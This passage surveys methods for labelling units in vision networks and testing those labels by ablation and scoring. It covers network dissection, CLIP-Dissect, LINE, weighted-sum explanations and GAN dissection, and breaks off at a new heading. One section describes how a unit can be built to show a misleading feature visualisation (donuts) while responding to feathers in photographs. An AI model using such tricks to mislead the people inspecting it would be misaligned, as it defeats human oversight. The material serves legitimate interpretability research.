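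The comparison isn't entirely fair to network dissection. A photograph may contain a bus even if its class label names something else. A random set of 100 images would contain a bus only about a quarter of the time, so most of these units do favour buses. Class labels can also be narrower than what a unit responds to. ImageNet has several other kinds of butterfly, so a unit that responds to orange and black wings would count as a poor monarch detector. Gale and colleagues conclude that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown pattern that is more common in monarchs than in other images. That is a good reason to distrust the label "monarch", but a weaker reason to think the unit has no consistent theme.

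How selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a matter of definition. By one standard that Gale and colleagues consider reasonable, a unit must have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold. Its recall and precision would then both exceed 0.5, so its IoU would exceed one third, more than eight times network dissection's cut-off. The best unit in MIT CSAIL's report on AlexNet, which scored 0.19 for cars, would fall well short, though its score is based on pixels and the proposed standard on images.

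### When the list lacks the right word

A label can also be poor because the vocabulary has no better word. In 2020, Mu and Andreas proposed compositional labels as a partial remedy. These join words from the list with AND, OR and NOT. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the procedure. A program turns the unit's activations into a mask, as in network dissection, and searches for the logical expression whose mask has the highest IoU with the unit's mask. OR joins the areas of two concepts, AND keeps the area they share, and AND NOT removes the second area from the first.

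Suppose a unit's mask covers 20 pixels, and that no pixel has both the label "water" and the label "river".

| Label | Pixels it covers | Overlap with the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 12 | 8 | 0.33 |
| water OR river | 22 | 15 | 0.56 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 17 | 15 | 0.68 |

Adding "river" covers seven more pixels where the unit was active, and removing blue areas drops five where it was inactive. There are too many expressions to try every one, so the program uses a beam search, which keeps the best few expressions of each length and extends only those.

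Labels built with logical operators suit polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated patterns, because OR can list those patterns. But a higher score isn't enough to show that a longer label is better. The search can always keep the shorter label, so allowing more words never lowers the score on the images used for the search, and some words will raise it by coincidence. Logical operators also can't express a concept missing from Broden, such as "the corner of a room", unless some combination of its existing concepts happens to cover corners.

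Other methods write the label in free text. MILAN (Hernandez et al., 2022) trains a captioning network on human-written descriptions of image regions, then applies it to the regions that activate a unit most. It can produce phrases that are not on any fixed list. However, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) argue in *LINE* that such methods often produce descriptions that are too specific and miss the broader concept.

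*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) keeps a list of words but removes the need for labelled images. It relies on CLIP, a model from OpenAI with one encoder for images and another for text, which turn a photograph and a phrase that describes it into similar vectors. The method has three steps:

1. For every image i and every phrase j, multiply the two vectors to get a score Pᵢⱼ for how well the phrase fits the image.
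2. Run the same images through the network under study and average the unit's activation map over each image, which gives one number per image.
3. Choose the phrase whose column of scores is most similar to the unit's list of activations.

Because nobody has to outline the concepts in each image, the list of possible labels can hold thousands of words and the images can come from any source. But the method ignores where in the image a unit responds, so it has less evidence for telling a lamp from a nightstand when the two always appear together. The label may also be wrong if CLIP confuses two concepts.

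*LINE* labels units without a fixed list of concepts. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, the five that score highest for the unit and five drawn at random. A language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept that summarises the top three, and the program scores it the same way. In one example, the scoreboard began with "pool table", and the search found that "weightlifting" activated the unit more strongly. The summary step can then suggest a broader concept, such as "physical exercise". On average, about a quarter of the concepts *LINE* found were missing from the predefined vocabularies.

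"Weightlifting" and "pool table" have little in common as objects, so this case shows how misleading the nearest available word can be. But the search selects whatever activates the unit most, and a unit's highest activations may not be representative of the rest.

### The strongest responses may not be typical

Most labelling methods look only at the top of a unit's range. Network dissection uses the highest 0.5% of activations, MILAN uses 15 images, and the standard version of *CLIP-Dissect* uses 100. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on the network those images account for. They took a ResNet-50, set one unit's activation to zero, and recorded the change for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The impact on an image was

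impact = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2,

where the loss is a number that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. They express both changes as fractions of the network's total. For each unit, they then ranked the images by activation and added up the sizes of the impacts from the top down.

| Most activating images included | Share of all images | Share of the unit's total impact |
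|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 100 images contributes more than seven times as much as an average image, but there are so few of them that together they account for only 1.5% of the total. Their share is larger in late layers than in early ones, though it is still only 2% in the last group of layers.

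These shares probably understate the role of strong activations somewhat. The calculation adds up the size of every change regardless of direction, so tiny changes on thousands of images accumulate instead of partly cancelling. Still, the bottom half of the activation range accounts for over a fifth of the impact, so a label that ignores it could miss something important.

One unit in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower activations to dogs and similar animals. Labels based on its top images mention only the snow. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a unit by a weighted sum of concepts. Their label for this unit begins

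2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …

To predict the unit's activation on a photograph, a program estimates the probability that each concept is present, multiplies it by that concept's weight and adds the results. The probabilities come either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The weights come from a regression on 70% of the images, across the whole range of activations. A search then keeps up to ten concepts, stopping earlier if another would add little.

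Such a label gives a numerical prediction of the unit's activation, so its accuracy can be measured. Oikarinen and Weng tested these labels on 10,000 images not used in the fitting. They estimated the probabilities with a different SigLIP model, because if the same model were used to create and score a label, its errors could inflate the score. They tested older methods the same way, treating each single label as a sum with one term. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and real activations in the second-to-last layer.

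| Network | Network dissection | MILAN | *CLIP-Dissect* | Weighted sum, existing labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, Places | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | – | – | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | – | – | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The last two networks are vision transformers, whose units in that layer have no activation map for the two older methods to use. Weighted sums have an advantage in this test because they use up to ten concepts where the others use one, and because the regression is designed to predict the whole range of activations. Network dissection was not designed to predict weak activations. Even the best scores are low. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation, and one of 0.12 to less than 2%.

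A stricter test replaces the unit's real activation with the predicted one and measures how much the network's loss changes. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the unit's average scores 0. In the last group of layers in ResNet-50, the weighted sums from SigLIP scored 0.07, and none of the older labels scored above about 0.02. By this measure, replacing the unit's activation with the prediction from any of these labels is little better than replacing it with the unit's average.

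### Synthetic preferred images

Synthetic preferred images go even further from typical behaviour, because an optimiser can push a unit well beyond anything a photograph produces. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that such an image can have nothing to do with a unit's response to photographs. They built a deceptive unit A into Inception V1 from a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to donuts, and a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. In simplified form,

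A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, the second term is zero and A equals D. A person who looks at the unit's preferred image sees a donut, although in photographs the unit ignores donuts and responds to feathers. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time, partly because the optimisation starts from random noise, which is easy to tell from a photograph. Applying the trick to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

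A second trick, which needed no classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 almost the same preferred image without changing the network's accuracy. It works because synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so an added unit can stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce.

Few people will encounter a network built to deceive them, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, using output units whose class is known. If a synthetic image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They compared the overlap between the units activated by synthetic images and by photographs with two baselines: the overlap between two photographs of the same class, which is the most one could expect, and the overlap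 between photographs of different classes. The network processed synthetic and natural images along largely different paths.

This is a serious objection to treating a preferred image as a picture of normal processing. The name a person reads off the image may still be right, since a strange-looking cat can activate the "cat" output by an unusual route and still be recognisably a cat. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that preferred images can be guaranteed reliable only if one already knows a great deal about the network. A name based on a synthetic image therefore needs to be checked against photographs.

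People often can't find a name for a unit. Gale and colleagues made 100 preferred images for each unit and asked five or six volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the output units, but for only 4% of the units in the fifth convolutional layer. Colours, shapes and textures didn't count, which must have excluded some units with a clear theme. Everyone saw an object in one unit's images, and the agreed name was "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest mean activity selectivity was "monitor".

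### Units that respond to an absence

A unit may be active partly because something is missing. Hesse and colleagues define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's activation. In their example, a network can recognise Irish setters both by the presence of a setter's features and by the absence of other breeds' snouts.

The unit needs only a negative weight from an earlier unit that responds to the concept, and something else that activates it when the concept is absent. For example, suppose f is the strength of reddish fur, s is the strength of a spaniel's snout, and the unit computes max(0, 2f − 3s).

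| Fur | Spaniel's snout | Before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

Suppose a unit responds to reddish fur unless a spaniel's snout is present. Its maximally activating images all show reddish fur, so its label will be "fur". The label has perfect precision but poor recall wherever spaniels are common, and the reason can't be found in the top images because none of them contains a spaniel's snout. Synthetic preferred images also leave the snout out, since including it would lower the activation. A heat map of a setter photograph can't reveal the snout's effect either, because the photograph doesn't contain a spaniel's snout to highlight.

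Compositional labels don't quite solve the problem either. As Hesse and colleagues point out, "AND NOT blue" means only that the unit's mask and the blue areas rarely overlap in one collection of images. Only an experiment can show that adding blue would suppress the unit. Weighted sums fail for a different reason when they use activations after ReLU. The last three rows of the table all end in zero, so the regression can't distinguish a suppressed unit from one that has nothing to respond to.

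Hesse and colleagues propose two small changes to existing methods. One is to search for the image that minimises the unit's value before ReLU, which in the example would show a spaniel's snout without reddish fur. The other is to compute heat maps for "Irish setter" on photographs of other breeds, where regions with negative attributions mark what counts against a setter. They tested both changes on a small network whose weights they had set by hand to detect rightward motion and subtract leftward motion, so they knew the right answer. Standard methods revealed only the rightward motion, while the modified ones revealed both. In a trained network, attributions can be noisy, and Hesse and colleagues caution that a negative region doesn't by itself prove that the unit encodes an absence.

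### Testing a label on other images

A labelling method picks the best match on one set of images, often called the probing data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to training a classifier. Training searches for a network that matches a human concept, while labelling searches for a human concept that matches part of a network. The same statistical theory therefore applies to both. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score of a given label on n relevant images is within

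r = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of its true value. For precision, the relevant images are those that activate the unit, for recall those that contain the concept, and for IoU those that do either.

Rare concepts are the main difficulty. The average scene concept in Broden has 38 images, so at 95% confidence the formula gives an error of up to 0.22 in the recall of a scene label. For the average object concept, with 491 images, the limit is 0.06.

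Choosing the best of many labels increases the risk of a lucky match, so the theory divides δ by the number of labels. Yan and colleagues simulate a typical case in which 7% of images activate the unit, contain the concept or both. With 10,000 images and a vocabulary the size of Broden's, the theory guarantees that the chosen label's true IoU is within 0.18 of the best label's. This margin is too wide to be very informative about detectors in AlexNet, most of which score below 0.10, but it is a worst-case figure and the usual error will be smaller. Allowing every pair of Broden's concepts joined by AND, OR or AND NOT expands the vocabulary to about 2.9 million labels, yet the same guarantee needs only about 72% more images.

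Yan and colleagues measure stability directly. They resample the probing data many times, label the unit each time and report a set of possible concepts with a guaranteed probability of including the right one. A unit labelled "lamp" in some samples and "vase" in others would get both names. The guarantee depends on the probing images being a random sample of the images the network will be used on, so it does not apply if they come from a different source. Yan and colleagues imagine a unit in a chest X-ray network that appears to respond to cloudy lungs but really responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images.

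New images can distinguish between two such explanations, and image generators can now produce them as needed. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) first pick units whose strongest responses stand out from their usual ones. They crop each unit's top 20 images to the active region, sort the crops into groups and use CLIP to suggest two concepts per group. An image generator then makes pictures of each concept, and the label's activation rate reflects how reliably those pictures activate the unit strongly. For one unit in a ResNet-18, the suggested concepts included "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat, so the beards were probably in the top photographs only because the curly-coated dogs had them.

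They also tested labels from older methods on the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50.

| Method | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| Network dissection | 45% |
| MILAN | 46% |
| *CLIP-Dissect* | 55–58% |
| Ji and colleagues | 86% |

The older labels fail about half the time. The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because the method discards concepts that fail this same check and avoids units without a distinct response. Generated pictures also test only recall, so the label "black poodle" could get a perfect activation rate for a unit that responds to all dogs.

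### Scoring the label

Every method above comes with its own score, and some scores can't detect an obviously bad label. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests of these scores, modelled on the randomisation tests for heat maps. Both start with the correct concept for a unit and the images labelled with that concept. The missing labels test removes the label from a random half of those images, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, which imitates a concept that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues ran them on units from vision and language models, and also on idealised units that match a concept perfectly. The table shows how often some of the 18 scores fell for the real units.

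| Score | Falls when half the labels go | Falls when the labels double |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Chance that an image with the concept activates the unit more than one without it | 53% | 100% |
| Difference in average activation with and without the concept | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation, half the images chosen from the most activating | 88% | 60% |
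| Correlation, images chosen at random | 99% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 94% | 99.8% |

Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images. Deleting five of its labels changes the accuracy by only 0.0005, because nearly all images neither contain the concept nor activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues required a change of more than 0.001 to pass. Only five scores passed both tests on real and idealised units: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve.

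Some of the evidence for network dissection is based only on precision, which can't detect labels that are too broad. Bau, Zhou and colleagues asked raters whether a label described a unit's most active regions. Raters would have accepted "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs. They approved 71% of the fifth-layer labels, which shows that those labels fit the units' strongest responses but not that they are specific enough.

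Tests on generated images have the opposite bias. A generator given the label "black poodle" makes pictures of black poodles but not of the other dogs the unit responds to, so labels that are too narrow score well. This matters for *LINE*, whose main benchmark uses generated images and the fourth and fifth scores in the table. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, its labels scored 0.97 out of 1 on the fourth, against 0.87 for *CLIP-Dissect*. But when Zaigrajew and colleagues calculated the correlation between the units' activations on photographs and how well the labels fitted those photographs, the averages were only 0.08 and 0.03. *LINE* proposes a broader concept at the end, which is meant to counter excessive narrowness. Its correlations were the highest of four methods in four of six settings, but still very low.

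IoU passes both tests, which supports network dissection's choice of score. But the tests show only whether the right concept scores higher than one that is too broad or too narrow, so they don't support any particular cut-off.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested which scores identify the right label when it is known, mostly on output units, whose classes are fixed by training. Correlation did best, with 0.88 on a scale where 1 means every correct label outscores every incorrect one. IoU reached 0.81 and precision 0.67. They suggest that correlation does better because it uses the full range of activations, whereas IoU reduces each one to "active" or "inactive". Hidden units are harder to label than output units because nobody trained them to match a word, and some may not fit any available label well.

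## Do the labelled units matter to what the network does?

Even if a unit is correctly labelled "lamp", the later layers may give it so little weight that it hardly affects the score for "bedroom". Researchers test this by changing the unit's activation and measuring how the score changes.

### Switching a unit off

The usual way of doing this is ablation. A program sets a unit's activation to zero at every position in every image, runs the test images through the network again and calculates

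damage = accuracy with the unit − accuracy without it.

Ablation sets a unit's output to zero, which is an abnormal value for some units. A lamp unit that outputs 8 on lamps and 0 elsewhere is usually at zero, so ablating it gives the later layers the same input from that unit as a room without lamps would. But another unit might always output between 5 and 7. The later layers adjusted to that steady input during training, so setting it to zero changes their totals by more than the unit's normal variation between photographs does. Accuracy could collapse even if the differences between 5 and 7 carried no information.

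The alternative is to set the unit to its average activation, which removes the differences between images. This also has a drawback, because a lamp unit held at its average gives a faint lamp signal in every image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tried both values on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and chose zero because it did significantly less damage. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, studied networks without convolutional layers and found a few cases where the average did slightly less damage.

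Ablation can also miss units that matter. Suppose two units each output 2 when a lamp is present, and the next layer detects a lamp if their sum exceeds 1. Switching off either unit still leaves a sum of 2, so both would look useless if tested one at a time, but switching off both leaves 0 and the lamp is missed. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found this kind of redundancy in a small network for handwritten digits, where removing two units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

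Finally, ablation tests only the network as trained. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that the network was trained with the unit present, so damage from removing it doesn't show that a network has to learn such a unit. When Meyes and colleagues removed up to 80% of the filters in one layer of VGG-19, a single round of further training restored most of the lost accuracy. If accuracy doesn't recover, the cause may be a general loss of capacity rather than the loss of those particular units. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), which removes single weights instead of units, raises this possibility for a network without its largest 10% of weights.

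### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues asked whether the units that are easiest to interpret are also the ones the network depends on. They measured each unit's class selectivity, the "mean activity selectivity" from the butterfly example, for the class that activates the unit most on average. They then ablated units one at a time in three networks and compared each unit's selectivity with how much ablating it changed the network's loss.

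In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095, where 1 would mean that removing a more selective unit always did more damage. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units had no more effect than removing unselective ones.

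Other experiments in the same paper suggest that networks that rely more on single units generalise less well. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks of one design trained on the same true labels, the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explanations based on highly selective units, including images synthesised to activate a unit strongly, may be misleading.

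Some of the negative correlation could come from analysing units from different layers together. Selectivity rises with depth, while removing a unit from an early layer tends to do more damage. Suppose two early units have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2 and cause damage of 5 and 6, and two late units have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7 and cause damage of 1 and 2. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage, but across all four units, damage tends to fall as selectivity rises. Amjad and colleagues found this reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, in their own networks when they removed many units in order of selectivity. It can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and found that early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation and later layers showed no relationship.

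The more important limit for network dissection is that class selectivity is different from matching a concept. "Lamp", for example, is not a scene category. A perfect lamp unit would be active in bedrooms, hotel rooms and living rooms, so its class selectivity could be low. Morcos and colleagues say that they measured selectivity only for classes and that their result may not extend to other kinds of selectivity.

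### Damage to single classes

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured the loss of accuracy on each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds from the fifth convolutional layer lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Together, those two losses account for 38/365, or about 0.1 points, of the overall drop.

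A made-up example with 100 equally common classes shows how selectivity can predict damage to single classes but not to overall accuracy.

| Class | Change after removing a bed unit (points) | Change after removing an unselective unit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | −20 | −0.5 |
| Youth hostel | −15 | −0.5 |
| Hospital room | +5 | −0.5 |
| Each of the other 97 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | −0.3 | −0.5 |

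Removing the bed unit does less damage overall but 40 times as much damage to the class it affects most. The gain for hospital rooms is plausible, since some of them may have been misclassified as bedrooms while the bed unit was active. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports the same trade-off. Deleting selective units reduced performance on the category they responded to and improved it on others, and deleting some of them improved overall performance.

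Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit tends to reduce overall accuracy less, but found that it causes a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class. A unit's intersection over union with its best-matching concept also predicted this drop, though less strongly, which they attribute to concept units contributing to many classes. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

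With 365 classes and only 200 test images for each, some large drops in accuracy will occur by chance. To check this, Zhou and colleagues ablated random directions in the same layer. This lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than ablating single units did, so chance doesn't explain the result. Removing several units together had larger effects. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units made a negligible difference.

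They also tested whether a unit's concepts predict its role. They trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets to predict which scene class would lose the most accuracy if a unit were removed, given the unit's overlap with each of 1,198 concepts. On units from two other AlexNets with different starting weights, it was right 38.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random. This connects what a unit responds to with what it does, but it doesn't show how informative the single best label is, because the classifier used the overlaps with all the concepts.

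### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau and colleagues carried out the most complete version of this experiment in 2020. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They labelled each unit by comparing its highest 1% of activations with a segmentation network's output for 1,825 concepts.

They then set each unit to zero in turn, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one class from all the others. This test gives the class and the rest equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt performance on the training images. They then removed groups of units according to this ranking and measured the effect on separate images, so that a unit that ranked highly by luck would not inflate the result.

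For "ski resort", the four most important units had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | "Ski resort" against all other classes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

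If the intact network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, its score of 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. The score of 53.5% after removing 20 units, or 4% of the layer, would mean that it recognises only about 7%, yet overall accuracy falls by less than a percentage point. Those 20 units alone are also nearly enough to separate ski resorts from other scenes.

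The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Little of the harm probably comes from zero being an abnormal value for these units, since zeroing 492 units should then have reduced accuracy more than zeroing 20.

Bau and colleagues also counted, for each unit, the classes for which it was among the four most important units. Units that mattered to many classes matched concepts best, and those that mattered to one or none matched worst. This fits the earlier results. A snow unit can help the network recognize ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so its class selectivity may be modest even though its label is good. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that being useful to many classes makes a unit easier to name.

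Activation in the important units also changed when the network was fooled. An adversarial attack alters an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. When Bau and colleagues altered an image of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, activation fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activation changed most were the ones that ablation had identified as important to the correct class or the wrong one.

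### Adding and removing objects in generated images

Image generators allow a more direct test, because the effects of their units are visible. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to turn random numbers into realistic images. Its units act before the image exists, so a unit whose activation map matches the trees in the finished image may be helping to produce them.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, measured this by forcing a group of units on and off:

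effect = average area of the object with the units on − average area with the units off.

Turning units off means setting their activations to zero, and turning them on means setting their activations to the level typical where the object is present. There are too many possible groups of units to test each one, so an optimisation procedure searches for the group with the largest effect.

Bau and colleagues later studied a network that generates church scenes. When they switched off the 20 units that best matched trees, the area of trees across 10,000 images fell by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Forcing 20 door units on could add a door whose size and style suited the building.

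Some units caused visible flaws in the generated images. Bau and colleagues picked out 20 such units by eye in about ten minutes and removed them. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. In 72.4% of comparisons, people judged the repaired image more realistic than the original.

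The interventions did not always work. Activating door units in the sky or on a tree had almost no effect, because later layers suppressed the change. In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator learns some objects as essential to a type of room. Redundancy is another possible explanation. One layer of a living-room generator had 65 units that matched sofas, so switching off 20 may leave many others that can still produce them.

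The tree experiment shows that labelled units can cause what their labels describe. It is weaker evidence about classifiers, where the label describes something in the input and the unit affects a class score.

### Selective units that a network can do without

Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problems of ablation by changing how networks were trained. They added a term for the units' average class selectivity to the usual loss:

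new loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. Penalising it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by more than 2%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. They checked whether selectivity had moved from single units to combinations of units, but this did not appear to explain the result. Rewarding selectivity made the networks worse.

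So networks don't need class-selective units to classify images well. This is compatible with the ski-resort experiment, since one network may rely on selective units even if a network trained differently doesn't need them. These units may also matter more early in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing them did more damage then than later.

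Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, challenged the idea that the units most selective for a class are the important ones, even for recognising that class. They tested AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. For each class, they divided the units in a layer into 16 equal groups according to how selective the units were for that class and how active they were on average over all images. They then removed one group at a time and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

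Only some of the selective groups mattered. The largest losses came from removing units that were both highly selective and highly active. In one AlexNet layer, removing these units lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average in the network's ranking of classes. Removing other selective groups had little effect, even though a linear classifier could identify the class accurately from their activations. Hayne and colleagues therefore warn that a classifier trained on a layer's activations may find information that the network hardly uses. This supports Olah's objection to directions found by training such classifiers.

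Part of the effect may come from the intervention itself. Setting a very active unit to zero changes the next layer's input more than doing the same to a less active one, and zero is more likely to be an abnormal value for the very active unit. Even so, the result shows a limitation of network dissection. The method uses a separate threshold for each unit and so, by design, ignores differences in overall activation. Two units can therefore have the same label and score but very different influence.

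### Vision transformers and learned dictionaries

Recent ablation studies remove larger parts of networks and often find the same pattern, in which accuracy changes on individual classes but barely changes overall. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) removed attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between image patches. Removing heads linked to gender raised accuracy on "doctor" by 7.6 percentage points and lowered it on "nurse" by 5.4, but average accuracy over the 19 affected classes rose only from 58.1% to 58.7%.

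*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) searches a vision transformer for circuits, groups of connected units that together represent a concept. Removing the circuits lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81, so the size of the drop depended on which units were removed. This comparison doesn't test whether the concepts assigned to the circuits are right.

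Redundancy can also differ widely within one model. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) studied InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images. To make it fail on images of dogs, the researchers had to switch off 20,000 of the 239,616 units in its vision encoder, about 8%. In the small module that passes visual information to the language model, switching off 70 of 9,216 units was enough. These numbers are upper limits, because a better way of choosing units might cause the same failure with fewer.

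Ablating a dictionary element involves encoding the activations, setting the element to zero and decoding the result. Encoding and decoding alone change the activations, so ablation requires an extra control. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a run that encodes and decodes without removing anything, and another that removes a random element.

Alternatively, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, keep the original activations h and add only the intended change:

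h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw,

where z is the element's activation, w is its direction and γ sets the strength. With γ = 1 nothing changes, and with γ = 0 the element's contribution disappears without any reconstruction error.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that removing chosen elements from one layer of CLIP raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 22.4% to 36.6%, while removing random elements from that layer had no effect. But this was the best result among 12 layers, and in some other layers removing chosen elements slightly lowered that group's accuracy.

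### How much causation does ablation establish?

The experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Bau and colleagues support the claim that small groups of units in trained convolutional networks are necessary for recognising particular classes and, in one layer of VGG-16, nearly sufficient. The evidence for any single unit is weaker, because other units can compensate when it is removed, which hides its importance, and setting its activation to zero can also make it seem more important than it is.

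Ablation alone can show that the bed unit matters, but not that it matters because it detects beds. It removes all of the unit's responses, including any to blankets, bunk ladders or other things the label leaves out. The label is usually based on the unit's strongest activations, which may account for only a small part of its effect. The unit could be essential for recognising youth hostels even if its response to beds contributes little.

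To test whether a labelled object affects its unit, Zaigrajew and colleagues use an image generator to remove the object from a photograph while keeping the rest of the scene, then check whether the unit's activation falls. This can show that a bed affects the bed unit, but not that the unit passes the effect on to the "bedroom" score, because the bed may influence that score through other units.

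To test the whole chain from object to unit to score, one could remove the bed from a photograph, record how far the score for "bedroom" falls, then restore the bed unit's original activation map. The share of the lost score that returns would measure how much of the bed's influence passes through that unit. Neither the 2018 ablation study nor the 2020 one did this.

Researchers can measure a unit's effect on the output and may still not know which visual property it represents. Gu and colleagues describe two dictionary elements that are active in almost the same parts of the same photographs, although one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. They change one element at a time and use a decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image that shows the difference. To test whether this helps, they asked a language model to predict which of two new images would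 activate an element more. For one vision model, adding the altered images to the most activating ones raised the language model's accuracy from 66.3% to 68.2% on a collection of bird photographs, but lowered it from 74.7% to 71.4% on ImageNet. Examples of images that barely activated the element helped more on both datasets.

All of this evidence concerns averages over many images, but explaining one prediction requires evidence about that photograph. The lamp unit may matter for recognizing bedrooms in general but not for a photograph in which the bed alone is enough for the network to recognize the room. Researchers can ablate the unit on that photograph or estimate its share of the score with gradients, as the conductance method does.

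## Can people recognise what a unit responds to?

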